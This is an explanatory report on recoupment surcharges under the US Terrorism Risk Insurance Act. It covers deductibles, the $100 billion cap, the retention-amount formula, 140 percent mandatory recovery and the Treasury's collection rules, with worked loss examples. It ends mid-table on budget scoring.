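# Post-event recoupment surcharges under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, and whether the method could work for AI catastrophes

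## How the Act splits a terrorism loss between insurers and the government

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act is a US federal law, enacted in November 2002, under which the government pays part of what commercial insurers lose in a terrorist attack. The Treasury charges insurers nothing for this cover. If it has to pay, it later recovers some or all of the money through a surcharge, a percentage added to the premiums of commercial insurance policies across the country. This recovery is usually called recoupment. No attack has yet triggered it, but the Act is an unusually detailed plan for paying for a catastrophe first and raising the money afterwards. It is therefore worth examining as a model for other losses too large for private insurers, including any that AI systems might cause.

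### Why insurers stopped covering terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, American commercial insurance policies generally covered terrorism at no separate charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) from the Federal Insurance Office, the Treasury unit that helps run the program. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, reimbursed about two-thirds of that cost.

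The reinsurers had no public data or models for pricing another such attack, and most stopped covering the risk within months. According to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022), a Congressional Research Service overview, the insurers that sell policies directly to businesses then withdrew or tried to, because they had no better information than the reinsurers and would have to bear all of the next loss themselves. Most state regulators let them exclude terrorism from commercial policies, as insurers had long done with war.

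The gap in terrorism cover mattered outside the insurance industry because many real estate, construction and energy deals cannot close without insurance. It is unclear how much damage the gap did, because the evidence is, according to Webel, largely anecdotal. Congress feared the damage enough to act anyway. The 2002 Act required insurers to offer terrorism cover again, and in return the government promised to pay part of the losses above what private insurers carry. Congress meant the program to last three years, while insurers rebuilt their capacity and learned to price the risk, but has since renewed it four times.

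### What the Treasury Secretary has to certify

The federal government can pay only after the Treasury Secretary formally certifies that an event was an act of terrorism. The criteria are in the amended statute, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury publishes as *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. It must cause damage in the United States, with exceptions for certain aircraft, ships and diplomatic premises. One or more individuals must have committed it as part of an effort to coerce the civilian population or to influence the government by coercion. The program therefore excludes accidents of any size and crimes committed purely for money.

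The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security but cannot delegate the decision, and no court can review it. Acts committed as part of a war that Congress has declared do not qualify, except for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. The original Act covered only foreign terrorism, and Congress added domestic terrorism in 2007.

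The Secretary also may not certify an act unless property and casualty insurance losses from it exceed $5 million. The President called the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 an act of terror, but insured losses in the lines that the program covers stayed below $5 million, as Webel notes, so the bombing could not qualify.

As of the end of September 2026, no Treasury Secretary had ever certified an act of terrorism under the program (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The description below of who pays what is therefore based only on the rules, and nobody has seen how quickly or smoothly they would work after a real attack.

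### Following one loss through the layers

The government pays only if an act is certified and total insured losses from certified acts in the calendar year exceed $200 million, a threshold known as the program trigger. Unlike the program trigger, the $5 million test for certification counts losses that policyholders bear because of exclusions or deductibles in their own policies, since it measures the size of the event.

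Once losses pass the trigger, the Treasury calculates its payment to each insurer separately. An insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its direct earned premium in the covered lines for the previous calendar year. Direct earned premium is the premium for the part of each policy's term that has already run, before deducting any reinsurance. The calculation combines the premiums of affiliated companies. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible (the federal share), and the insurer pays the other 20 percent as a co-payment.

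Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $10 billion of insured losses, and three insurers issued all the policies involved. This example uses invented figures and the Act's current rules.

| Insurer | Covered premium in 2025 | Deductible | Loss from the attack | Treasury pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| B | $5 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
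| C | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion |
| All three | $23 billion | $4.6 billion | $10 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.2 billion |

Insurer A has $4 billion of losses above its deductible and receives 80 percent of that. Insurer C does not reach its deductible and receives nothing, even though the industry's total losses far exceed the trigger.

The split depends heavily on how concentrated the losses are. If the same $10 billion fell evenly on ten insurers with $5 billion of covered premium each, every insurer would lose $1 billion, equal to its deductible, and the Treasury would pay nothing. So federal payments do not start at a fixed total loss. Webel's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, put the combined deductibles of all insurers at about $63 billion. He expected federal payments to start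 well below that sum, since an attack that hit every insurer in the country is close to impossible.

The trigger hardly matters to the largest 60 or so insurers, whose deductibles already exceed $200 million. It can matter a great deal to a small insurer, because the government pays nothing until industry losses pass $200 million, but then shares all of the insurer's losses above its deductible. Suppose an insurer with $100 million of covered premium, and so a $20 million deductible, faces $150 million of claims from an attack that affects no other insurer. Industry losses are under $200 million, so the insurer bears all $150 million. If other insurers had another $60 million of claims from the same attack, the total would pass the trigger. The small insurer would then bear its $20 million deductible plus a fifth of the remaining $130 million, or $46 million in all, and the Treasury would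 pay the other $104 million.

Insurers can buy private reinsurance for their deductibles and co-payments. This does not normally reduce what the Treasury pays them, but an insurer cannot collect more from its reinsurers and the Treasury combined than it lost.

The Act caps combined payments by insurers and the government for insured losses at $100 billion per calendar year. Above that cap, the Treasury pays nothing, and an insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing more. Policyholders bear the excess, since insurers would pay only part of their claims, in proportions that the Treasury Secretary sets. If an attack caused $150 billion of insured losses, the affected businesses would bear about $50 billion, unless Congress chose to do more.

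The cap also limits how much the Treasury could have to pay in a single year, and therefore how much it could later seek to recoup. If insured losses reached $100 billion and were spread widely enough for every insurer to use up its deductible, the deductibles would cover $63 billion and the government would pay about $30 billion of the rest. If a few insurers took nearly all the losses, the federal share would be much higher, though always under $80 billion.

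Congress has changed most of these numbers, mostly so that insurers pay more. The deductible began at 7 percent of premium and the co-payment at 10 percent. There was no program trigger until 2006, when it started at $50 million. The $5 million minimum and the $100 billion cap have not changed since 2002. Webel calculates that adjusting them for consumer prices would have raised them to nearly $9 million and nearly $180 billion in 2025. Because the deductible grows with premiums while the cap is fixed, the lower end of the range of losses the government shares has been rising, and the range has been narrowing, even when Congress does nothing.

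### Which policies are in, and who has to buy

The program applies to commercial property and casualty insurance, meaning roughly the policies that businesses buy against damage to their property and against claims by other people. The Federal Insurance Office lists the lines:

- fire and allied property lines, and boiler and machinery insurance
- commercial multiple peril policies, which bundle property and liability cover
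- ocean marine, inland marine and aircraft insurance
- workers' compensation
- products liability and most other general liability, including that of directors and officers

Commercial cyber insurance counts when an insurer writes it within one of these lines. Premiums across all these lines totaled $314.1 billion in 2024.

Congress excluded commercial auto, professional liability, medical malpractice, surety, burglary and theft, crop, farm owners', mortgage and title insurance from the program. It also excluded health and life insurance, federal flood insurance, certain financial guaranty insurance, reinsurance, and homeowners' and other personal policies. The Treasury would share losses only in the remaining lines, and customers of those same lines would later pay the surcharge.

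The program reimburses insurers only for what they owe under their policies, so it does not cover a loss that a policy excludes, even in a covered line. Most commercial property and liability policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, whether or not terrorists cause it. Webel's testimony describes weapons of these kinds as the most likely source of a very large terrorism loss, and much of the damage from such an attack might therefore fall outside the program. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because state law does not allow insurers to exclude terrorism or these causes of injury from it.

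Insurers writing covered lines must take part in the program and must offer terrorism cover in all their covered policies, on terms that do not differ materially from the cover for other kinds of loss. The Act does not set a price, though state insurance regulation may limit what insurers charge. Customers can decline the cover unless state law requires it. If a customer declines the standard offer, the insurer and customer may negotiate narrower cover.

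Most customers accept the offer of terrorism cover, with estimates ranging from around 60 percent to nearly 80 percent, depending on the measure. Insurers make no separate charge for about a third of the terrorism cover included in broader policies, and when they do charge, it is generally 2.5 to 3 percent of the premium. Webel suggests that free cover is a sign of how low some of the parties think the risk is. It probably also reflects the federal promise to share insurers' losses, though the two explanations are hard to separate while the program exists.

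### An expiry date that keeps moving

The program ends on December 31, 2027 unless Congress renews it. A lapse would affect coverage quickly. When Congress missed the deadline at the end of 2014, the program lapsed for only 12 days, but that was long enough to trigger terrorism exclusions that insurers had written to take effect if it ended.

The House passed H.R. 7128, a bill to extend the Act, by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own bill, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on September 28. Both bills would extend the Act by seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

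### Repayment in place of a premium

Unlike a private reinsurer, the Treasury does not charge insurers every year for taking on the government's share of this risk. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025, excluding captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. None of that went to the government in exchange for the backstop, and there is no federal fund set aside for an attack. The Treasury would pay the federal share directly, under a standing appropriation in the Act.

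Recoupment takes the place of the missing premium. The statute calls the surcharges "terrorism loss risk-spreading premiums," and they resemble premiums paid late. An ordinary premium, however, varies with the buyer's risk, and the buyer can avoid it by going without the cover. The surcharge would fall on policies in the covered lines whether or not the customer had bought terrorism insurance, and insurers would have to collect it whether or not they had received federal money. In the example above, Insurer C would add the surcharge to its customers' bills to repay help that went to A and B.

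The government's role therefore changes with the size of the loss. Insurers bear all of a small loss. In a middle range, the Treasury pays its share promptly and must then recover it. This makes it more like a lender than an insurer, and spreads the cost over several years and over commercial policyholders generally. For the largest losses, recovery becomes optional for some of the federal payment, and eventually for all of it, so the Secretary may leave that part with taxpayers. Where the middle range ends depends on how much insurers have borne themselves, compared with an industry-wide figure called the aggregate retention amount, about $58.7 billion for 2026.

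## The formula for what must be repaid

Section 103(e) of the Act sets out a short calculation for the amount that the Treasury must recover after an attack. Oddly, the required repayment rises with the size of the loss up to a threshold and then falls.

### The calculation

In the version of the Act that the U.S. Department of the Treasury publishes, paragraphs (6) and (7) of that section work with totals for a single calendar year:

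- L is all insured losses from certified acts of terrorism, up to the $100 billion cap.
- U is the part of L that insurers bear themselves, through their deductibles and co-payments.
- F is the federal payment, so F = L − U.
- P is the aggregate retention amount that the Treasury publishes for the year ($58.67 billion for 2026).
- A is the smaller of L and P.

The mandatory recoupment amount, M, is A − U, or zero if insurers have borne more than A. The Treasury must collect 1.4 × M through surcharges. The Secretary may also choose to recover the rest of the federal payment, F − M.

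For any loss up to P, A equals L, so M equals the whole federal payment and the Treasury must collect 140 percent of what it paid. For a loss above P, M is P − U, and the Treasury can choose whether to recover the rest of the federal payment. If insurers' own share reaches P, the Treasury does not have to recover any of its payment.

The formula in effect sets how much of a loss the private sector should bear. Insurers pay U when the claims come in, and commercial policyholders later pay M. As long as U is below A, U and M add up to A, so the private sector bears all of any loss up to P and $58.67 billion of any larger loss. The part that may stay with taxpayers, F − M, equals L − A, the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold.

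These sums leave out the extra 40 percent, which applies only to M and is the same whether the money is recovered in one year or in five. On a literal reading, a Secretary who also recovered all of the optional part would collect F + 0.4M, which is more than the government paid.

When deciding on the optional part, the Secretary must weigh the final cost to taxpayers, the state of the commercial insurance market, and whether small and medium-sized businesses can afford their insurance. The Secretary may also consider any other factor that seems appropriate, so this part is a political judgment that no one can predict from the formula.

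L and U would both be uncertain for some time. The Secretary must publish an estimate of insured losses within 90 days of an attack, use it to judge whether mandatory recoupment will apply, and update it at least once a year. Claims from a large attack can take years to settle, so the amount owed could change after collection begins.

### A loss that falls on one insurer

Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $6 billion of insured losses, all on policies from a single insurer with $5 billion of covered premium in 2025. The insurer's deductible is $1 billion. Of the $5 billion above that, the Treasury pays $4 billion and the insurer pays $1 billion.

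So L is $6 billion, U is $2 billion and F is $4 billion. The loss is far below the threshold, so A is $6 billion and M is $4 billion. The Treasury must collect 1.4 times M, or $5.6 billion. This is about 1.75 percent of 2024 premiums in the covered lines, which totaled $319.2 billion.

The private sector pays $7.6 billion for a $6 billion loss. The insurer pays $2 billion, and commercial policyholders across the country pay $5.6 billion. The Treasury collects $1.6 billion more than it advanced, before counting any interest on the advance.

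For losses of this size, the amount policyholders must repay depends only on how much the Treasury paid. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loss among three insurers, the Treasury paid $4.8 billion and would have to collect $6.72 billion from policyholders. When the same loss fell evenly on ten insurers, the Treasury paid nothing, so policyholders would owe nothing.

### Where the $58.67 billion comes from

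Since 2020 the threshold, called the insurance marketplace aggregate retention amount (IMARA), has been the average of the whole industry's deductibles over the previous three years. The U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) sets out the figures. Each year's deductibles are 20 percent of the previous year's premiums, so the 2026 threshold, which averages deductibles for 2023 to 2025, depends on premiums for 2022 to 2024.

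| Year of deductible | Year of premium | Covered premiums | Combined deductibles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | $269.5 billion | $53.9 billion |
| 2024 | 2023 | $291.4 billion | $58.3 billion |
| 2025 | 2024 | $319.2 billion | $63.8 billion |
| Average | | $293.4 billion | $58.67 billion |

The premium figure for 2024 is a little higher than the $314.1 billion given earlier for the same year, probably because the Treasury added data that insurers sent in after the deadline.

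The threshold was much lower when the program began. In 2002 Congress set it at $10 billion for losses up to the end of 2003, $12.5 billion for 2004 and $15 billion for 2005. When Congress extended the program in 2005, it raised the threshold to $25 billion for 2006 and $27.5 billion for 2007, where it stayed through 2014. The 2015 reauthorization raised it by $2 billion a year, from $29.5 billion in 2015 to $37.5 billion in 2019, and introduced the floating average for later years.

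These increases greatly changed who would pay for a big attack. In 2003, a $50 billion loss could have left as much as $40 billion outside mandatory recoupment. In 2026, the same loss would be under the threshold, and the Treasury would have to recover everything it paid.

The average rose by 56 percent from 2019 to 2026 without any further vote in Congress. The U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2021 under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* put it at $41.7 billion, and the corresponding notices put it at $45.0 billion for 2023, $48.5 billion for 2024 and $53.4 billion for 2025.

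The Treasury does not appear to have published the 2027 figure as of early December 2026, but it issued the previous two in the second half of December. The Federal Insurance Office reports covered premiums of $327.0 billion for 2025. Taking 20 percent of the average for 2023 through 2025 gives a rough estimate of about $62.5 billion for the 2027 figure. The official number may differ slightly if insurers have corrected their data.

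### What the lag does

The 2026 threshold is based on premiums from 2022 to 2024, which are on average three years old by 2026. Insurers' actual 2026 deductibles are based on their 2025 premiums and total about $65.4 billion. The threshold is therefore about $6.7 billion, or 10 percent, below the total it is meant to track.

This gap matters only when a loss exceeds the threshold. Each dollar of the gap then reduces M by a dollar and the amount the Treasury must collect by $1.40. If insurers bear half of an $80 billion loss, the Treasury must collect $26.1 billion under the published threshold. It would have to collect $35.6 billion if the threshold equaled insurers' current deductibles. While premiums are rising, the gap therefore favors commercial policyholders at the expense of taxpayers.

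The effect would reverse if premiums fell for several years. The threshold would then be higher than current deductibles, and policyholders would owe more after the market had shrunk.

The date of an attack can also matter, because the figure changes on January 1. The same $80 billion loss would have required collecting $18.7 billion if it had occurred on December 31, 2025, and $7.4 billion more if it had occurred a day later.

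### Why the required repayment peaks and then falls

The next table shows four losses under the 2026 threshold. It assumes that insurers bear half of each one.

| Insured losses | Treasury pays | Mandatory amount | Treasury must collect | Collection as a share of federal payment | Optional to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion | 140% | nothing |
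| $58.67 billion | $29.3 billion | $29.3 billion | $41.1 billion | 140% | nothing |
| $80 billion | $40 billion | $18.7 billion | $26.1 billion | 65% | $21.3 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $8.7 billion | $12.1 billion | 24% | $41.3 billion |

For losses up to $58.67 billion, a bigger loss means a bigger federal payment, and the Treasury must recover all of it. Above that, the private sector's total share stops growing. But insurers' own losses keep growing and count towards the same $58.67 billion, so policyholders have less to make up. In the table, each additional dollar of loss above the threshold costs insurers 50 cents and reduces the required collection by 70 cents.

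The extra 40 percent means that the Treasury starts losing money at a point somewhat above the threshold. If insurers bore half the loss, the Treasury would collect at least as much as it had paid for any loss up to about $68.5 billion. For a $100 billion loss, it would have to collect only $12.1 billion of the $50 billion it had paid. Policyholders may therefore repay the least after the largest disasters, unless the Secretary orders discretionary recoupment.

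This makes some sense, because an attack that costs insurers $50 billion would use up much of their capital, and they would probably raise prices to rebuild it. A large mandatory surcharge would add to those increases. But the formula doesn't directly account for market conditions. The relief for policyholders depends only on how far the loss exceeds an average of past deductibles and how much of the loss insurers have borne.

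The fall also has the odd effect that raising a loss estimate can reduce the required collection. If the Treasury first put losses at $58 billion and later raised its estimate to $80 billion, with insurers still bearing half, the required collection would drop from $40.6 billion to $26.1 billion, possibly after policyholders had started paying.

Grouping losses by calendar year affects the amount even more. Suppose two attacks each cause $50 billion of insured losses, and insurers bear half of each. If the attacks happen in different years, and the 2026 threshold applies to both, the Treasury must collect $35 billion for each, or $70 billion in all. If they happen in the same year, the formula treats them as one $100 billion loss, and the Treasury must collect $12.1 billion.

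A repeat of September 11, the attack that led Congress to pass the Act, would produce losses of about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, almost exactly the 2026 threshold. It would therefore lead to close to the largest mandatory repayment possible for a given split of losses between insurers and the government.

The falling part of the range may not last, because it exists only while the threshold is below the $100 billion cap. The gap between them shrank from $62.5 billion in 2019 to $41.3 billion in 2026. If the threshold kept growing at its average pace since 2021, about 7 percent a year, it would reach the cap in about 2034, and every federal payment from then on would be subject to mandatory recoupment. The threshold could easily take longer to reach the cap, since covered premiums grew by only about 2.4 percent in 2025. Congress could also change the threshold or the cap.

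### How the spread of losses changes the bill

Under the Act, insurers' share of losses falls as the losses become more concentrated, so the assumption that they bear half of every loss is convenient but has no basis in the Act. For insurers to bear half, a $20 billion loss would have to fall on insurers with combined premiums of $37.5 billion, and a $100 billion loss on insurers with $187.5 billion. Bigger attacks would probably affect more insurers, but the combined premiums of those insurers might not rise in proportion to the loss.

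The table below keeps the loss at $80 billion and varies only the affected insurers' combined premium. It assumes that each insurer loses more than its deductible.

| Covered premium of affected insurers | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Treasury must collect | Optional to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $24 billion | $56 billion | $48.5 billion | $21.3 billion |
| $150 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | $26.1 billion | $21.3 billion |
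| $250 billion | $56 billion | $24 billion | $3.7 billion | $21.3 billion |
| $300 billion | $64 billion | $16 billion | nothing | $16 billion |

For attacks that do the same insured damage, the required collection ranges from $48.5 billion to nothing. When the loss falls on a few insurers, the federal government pays a large share, and policyholders everywhere have to repay much of it. When the loss is spread across most of the industry, insurers cover nearly all of the $58.67 billion themselves, and in the last row they cover more than that.

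The optional amount is the same in the first three rows because it is $80 billion minus the threshold. Spreading the loss more widely moves part of the cost from policyholders to insurers. It reduces the amount that may stay with taxpayers only once insurers' own share passes the threshold.

Mandatory recoupment for 2026 cannot exceed $65.7 billion, about a fifth of one year's covered premiums. Insurers always bear at least 20 percent of the loss, so the maximum is 1.4 times 80 percent of $58.67 billion. The total would approach that limit only if a loss of almost exactly $58.67 billion fell on insurers with very little premium, which is hard to imagine.

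The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also found in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017) that recoupment depends on the size of the event and the premiums of the affected insurers. GAO noted that in some cases the government might not have to recoup all of its losses.

### Loss scenarios from GAO

In 2014, GAO tested changes to the program's terms. Naamane (2025), GAO's director for financial markets, summarized the results for a House subcommittee in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*. The main scenario was an attack in 2012 that caused $50 billion of insured losses, roughly the cost of September 11 in 2013 dollars. The loss fell on the ten largest commercial insurers, which GAO assumed had equal market shares.

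GAO estimated that $23 billion of federal cost would remain after mandatory recoupment under the terms in force in 2014, when the threshold was $27.5 billion. The formula gives nearly the same figure, $22.5 billion ($50 billion minus $27.5 billion), so GAO's estimate appears to leave out the surcharge above 100 percent of the mandatory amount.

GAO then changed one term at a time. Raising the threshold to $35 billion cut the remaining federal cost to $15 billion. Congress would have had to raise the deductible from 20 percent of premium to more than 35 percent to get a similar reduction. Raising the insurers' co-payment made no observable difference.

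When a loss L exceeds the threshold P, the federal cost left after mandatory recoupment is L − P as long as insurers bear less than P. A higher deductible or co-payment makes insurers pay more at first, but it reduces mandatory recoupment by the same amount, so the saving goes to policyholders through a smaller surcharge. Taxpayers begin to gain only when insurers' own share exceeds P.

The repayment formula is relevant to the 2026 debate over extending the program. A House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the federal share from 80 to 70 percent and raised the program trigger to $250 million, according to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, an article for actuaries. The cut in the federal share would have reduced what the Treasury paid out after an attack. In most cases it would not have lowered the final cost to taxpayers, because below the threshold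 the Treasury recovers the whole payment, and above it the mandatory recovery would have shrunk along with the payment. In both cases the Treasury would also have collected less from the extra 40 percent.

Changing the threshold would have had more effect, but neither chamber seems to have pursued this. Hermann describes the House bill as structured much like the 2019 law, with a faster timetable for certification and a minimum loss for certification that rises to $10 million in 2029. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) pushes back the deadlines for mandatory recoupment.

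### Loss scenarios from the Treasury

Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack to insurers and asks what it would cost them. The 2025 attack was in Newark, New Jersey. The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, which also disrupted the cloud services that depended on them. The Federal Insurance Office reports the answers by type of insurer. The table below shows their sums, and its last two rows apply the 140 percent rule to those totals.

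| | Newark | Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses | $1.5 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Treasury pays | $0.28 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Treasury must collect | $0.39 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Collection as a share of 2025 covered premiums | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The office concludes that the Treasury would recover all its payments in both cases. The formula implies this result, since even the Ashburn loss is only a quarter of the threshold. The exercise therefore does not test losses large enough to make recoupment partly optional.

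The totals are probably somewhat low, because the Treasury did not ask small insurers to take part and did not ask about liability claims. The Ashburn figure is also uncertain because nearly nine-tenths of the loss comes from cyber insurance. Naamane warns that cyberattacks may not meet the legal test for certification, and without certification there would be nothing to recoup. The physical damage in this scenario would make certification more likely.

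Captive insurers collect only about 5 percent of covered premiums, so their deductibles are low compared with the losses they can face. In the Newark scenario they would receive 98 percent of the federal money, and the larger domestic insurers would receive none. In the Ashburn scenario captives would receive 46 percent. Commercial policyholders across the country would repay these sums plus 40 percent, and much of the benefit would have gone to businesses that chose to insure themselves.

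## How the surcharge is set and collected

The formula gives a dollar amount. To collect it, the Treasury would have to convert it into a percentage and have insurers add that percentage to commercial insurance bills across the country. Subpart J of the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* regulations (2024) sets out the procedure.

Treasury staff wrote most of these rules in 2008 and 2009, borrowing from how states already collect premium taxes and the levies that pay the claims of failed insurers. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2009), two insurance trade associations, a rating bureau and one insurer commented on the draft, and none objected to the approach. The lack of objections is mild evidence that collection would work, since these groups know how insurers bill their customers. No policyholders commented, so the comments don't show how they would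 react.

### From a loss estimate to a percentage

The procedure starts with the Secretary's estimate of insured losses, which the statute requires within 90 days of the act of terrorism. The Treasury counts the 90 days from certification instead, and two commenters complained about the difference. The Treasury replied that an event becomes an "act of terrorism" under the statute only when the Secretary certifies it, and that there are no federal payments to recover before then. This reading is reasonable, but the Secretary has no deadline for certifying, so the estimate could come long after the attack.

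H.R. 7128, the House bill to extend the program, would limit part of this delay. Under the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), the Secretary would still choose when to start reviewing an event, but would have to announce the review within 30 days of starting it. If the Secretary did not certify the event within 90 days of the announcement, the event could no longer qualify.

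The Treasury then makes an initial determination of the amount to recover. It prefers to wait until insurers have settled and reported enough claims to give a credible figure, but it can use estimates if waiting would make it miss a collection deadline. It recalculates the amount at least once a year until the figure is final, and compares each new figure with what it has already collected.

The amount of information the Treasury needs depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is well below the aggregate retention amount, the Treasury needs only its own payment records. If the loss is near or above that amount, the Treasury also needs to know the losses of insurers that filed no claim because they never reached their deductibles. In the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2008), the Treasury expects to make a special request to those insurers for data.

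To set the percentage, the Treasury divides the amount it wants to collect by the industry's latest annual total of direct written premium, the premium charged on policies when insurers issue them. It may adjust for premiums that are clearly rising or falling. It prefers to run the surcharge for whole years because policies renew on different dates. A surcharge that ran only from January to June would apply to a business that renewed in March but not to one that renewed in October.

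The surcharge would normally begin on January 1, to match insurers' annual accounts, but the Treasury can choose another date if January 1 would be too late to meet a deadline. The Treasury wants to give insurers 180 days' notice so that they can change their billing systems. If it does not know the percentage by then, it plans to announce the start date first and the percentage at least 60 days before collection begins.

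### What policyholders owe

Policyholders owe the surcharge and pay it to their insurer along with the premium. It applies to policies in the covered lines that take effect or renew while the surcharge is in effect, and to any later changes in those policies' premiums. A policy that began earlier is not surcharged until it renews.

Customers who declined terrorism cover pay the surcharge at the same rate as everyone else. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, calls the surcharge a tax in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*. State and local governments that buy commercial insurance would pay too. The office's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014) estimated their share at tens of millions of dollars a year, on average across possible attacks.

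If a customer refuses to pay the surcharge, the insurer has the same remedies as for an unpaid premium, which commonly include canceling the policy. This probably makes the surcharge hard to evade, since many businesses need insurance to keep their loans or to employ people legally. A business can reduce what it owes only by spending less on covered insurance.

Some policies combine covered and excluded kinds of insurance. The surcharge applies only to the covered part of the premium. If the insurer did not price the parts separately, it must make a reasonable estimate of the covered part. If the excluded part is trivial, the insurer may apply the surcharge to the whole premium. The Treasury declined to define "trivial" but said that 25 percent is too much.

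The surcharge does not count as premium, so nobody may charge a fee or commission on it. The Treasury left open whether states could tax it.

### What insurers have to do

Insurers report and pay the surcharge monthly, by the last business day of the following month, and file an annual statement by March 1. Affiliated insurers report and pay separately, even though they share a single deductible. An insurer calculates its payment by applying the surcharge percentage to the premiums it has written. The Treasury designed the rules so that this amount should match what customers actually pay. Insurers may keep any interest they earn on the money before sending it to the Treasury. If billing every customer would cost more than the surcharge would raise, an insurer can pay the surcharge from its own funds instead.

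When an insurer refunds part of a premium, for example because a customer cancels, it must also refund the matching part of the surcharge. It then takes a credit on its next statement, and if its credits exceed its new surcharges, the Treasury pays it the difference. Insurers keep reporting for a year after the surcharge ends. After that, premium changes no longer lead to extra surcharges or surcharge refunds.

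The Treasury may inspect an insurer's books, and insurers must keep surcharge records for at least three years after the surcharge ends or the accounts are final, whichever is later. The Treasury expects to do less auditing of its own because the payments depend on premium figures that insurers already report to state regulators.

An insurer that fails to charge, collect or send on the surcharge faces a civil penalty, after a chance for a hearing. The maximum penalty in the 2024 regulations is $1,697,012 or the amount in dispute, whichever is greater, and the insurer must also pay the money it owes. An insurer that withheld $50 million could have to pay $100 million in total.

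### The 3 percent limit and when it applies

The Treasury would use this procedure for both mandatory and discretionary recoupment, but the statute sets a percentage limit only on the discretionary surcharge, which cannot exceed 3 percent of a policy's premium in any year. On 2024 premiums of $319.2 billion, a 3 percent surcharge would raise about $9.6 billion a year.

Before 2007 the 3 percent limit applied to both mandatory and discretionary surcharges. Congress restricted it to discretionary surcharges in the same law that introduced collection deadlines, probably because the limit could have made those deadlines impossible to meet. For a loss at the 2026 threshold with insurers bearing half, mandatory collection would be $41.1 billion, which would take more than four years to collect at 3 percent.

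The Secretary could apparently impose both surcharges at once. In the earlier example of an $80 billion loss, the Treasury must collect $26.1 billion and may recover another $21.3 billion. If it spread the mandatory part over two years, policyholders would pay 4.1 percent a year for that part and up to 3 percent a year for the optional part, or up to about 7.1 percent in all. The optional part would take a few months longer to collect.

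Before ordering discretionary recoupment, the Secretary must consider the cost to taxpayers, affordability for smaller businesses and market conditions. Market conditions include insurers' capital, profits and investment returns, and whether insurance prices are rising or falling, according to the statute as published by the U.S. Department of the Treasury.

The Treasury has said it wants to keep as much flexibility as possible and would apply these factors broadly. After an attack large enough to make discretionary recoupment possible, most of the factors would probably weigh against it, since insurers would be rebuilding their capital. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed in its 2007 and 2014 estimates that the Secretary would not use the power. Discretionary recoupment has no deadline, so a Secretary could also postpone the decision until the market recovered.

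### Adjusting for cities, rural areas and lines of insurance

The Secretary must also consider whether everyone should pay the same percentage. The statute lists:

- the economic effect on urban commercial centers, including rents and insurance premiums, especially for small businesses
- the lower exposure that rural areas and smaller commercial centers may have, and whether they would end up subsidizing others
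- the different exposure of each line of insurance to terrorism

The first two conflict. A city that has just been attacked has a good claim to relief, but the statute requires the Treasury to make up any mandatory amount it forgoes through such adjustments, by the same deadlines. Relief for cities therefore means higher charges for places that terrorists are unlikely to attack.

In the 2008 proposal and the 2009 rule, the Treasury said it would probably charge a single percentage of premiums. It argued that premiums already vary by location and line of insurance, so the same percentage takes more money from a business in a large city than from a similar one in a small town. It also doubted that it could draw up a detailed rate schedule in time.

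The argument about time is stronger. Premiums reflect every risk a policy covers, and terrorism is usually a small part of the total. A hotel on a hurricane-prone coast may pay a very high property premium while facing little risk of terrorism, and it would owe a large surcharge under a uniform percentage. The Treasury did say it might ease the economic effects by charging a lower percentage for longer, if the deadlines allowed.

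### Why the Treasury must collect 140 percent

The original Act required the Treasury to collect 100 percent of the mandatory amount but set no dates for collection. Congress raised the figure to 133 percent in 2007 and to 140 percent in 2015. The main reason appears to have been how CBO estimates the cost of bills ("scoring").

CBO assigns the program a cost even though the Treasury has never paid a claim under it. CBO averages over many possible outcomes, including the likely one of no attack, and counts the payments and surcharges that would fall within the next ten fiscal years. Surcharges collected after that do not reduce the estimated cost. This was already a problem with the 2005 extension. PropertyCasualty360's *Feds See TRIA 10-Year Cost as $1.5 Billion* (2006) reported that CBO expected only $720 million of revenue within the ten years.

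The problem was larger in 2007, when Congress considered a seven-year extension. CBO's October estimate appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2007* (2007).

| | 2008–2017 | After 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal payments to insurers | $6.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
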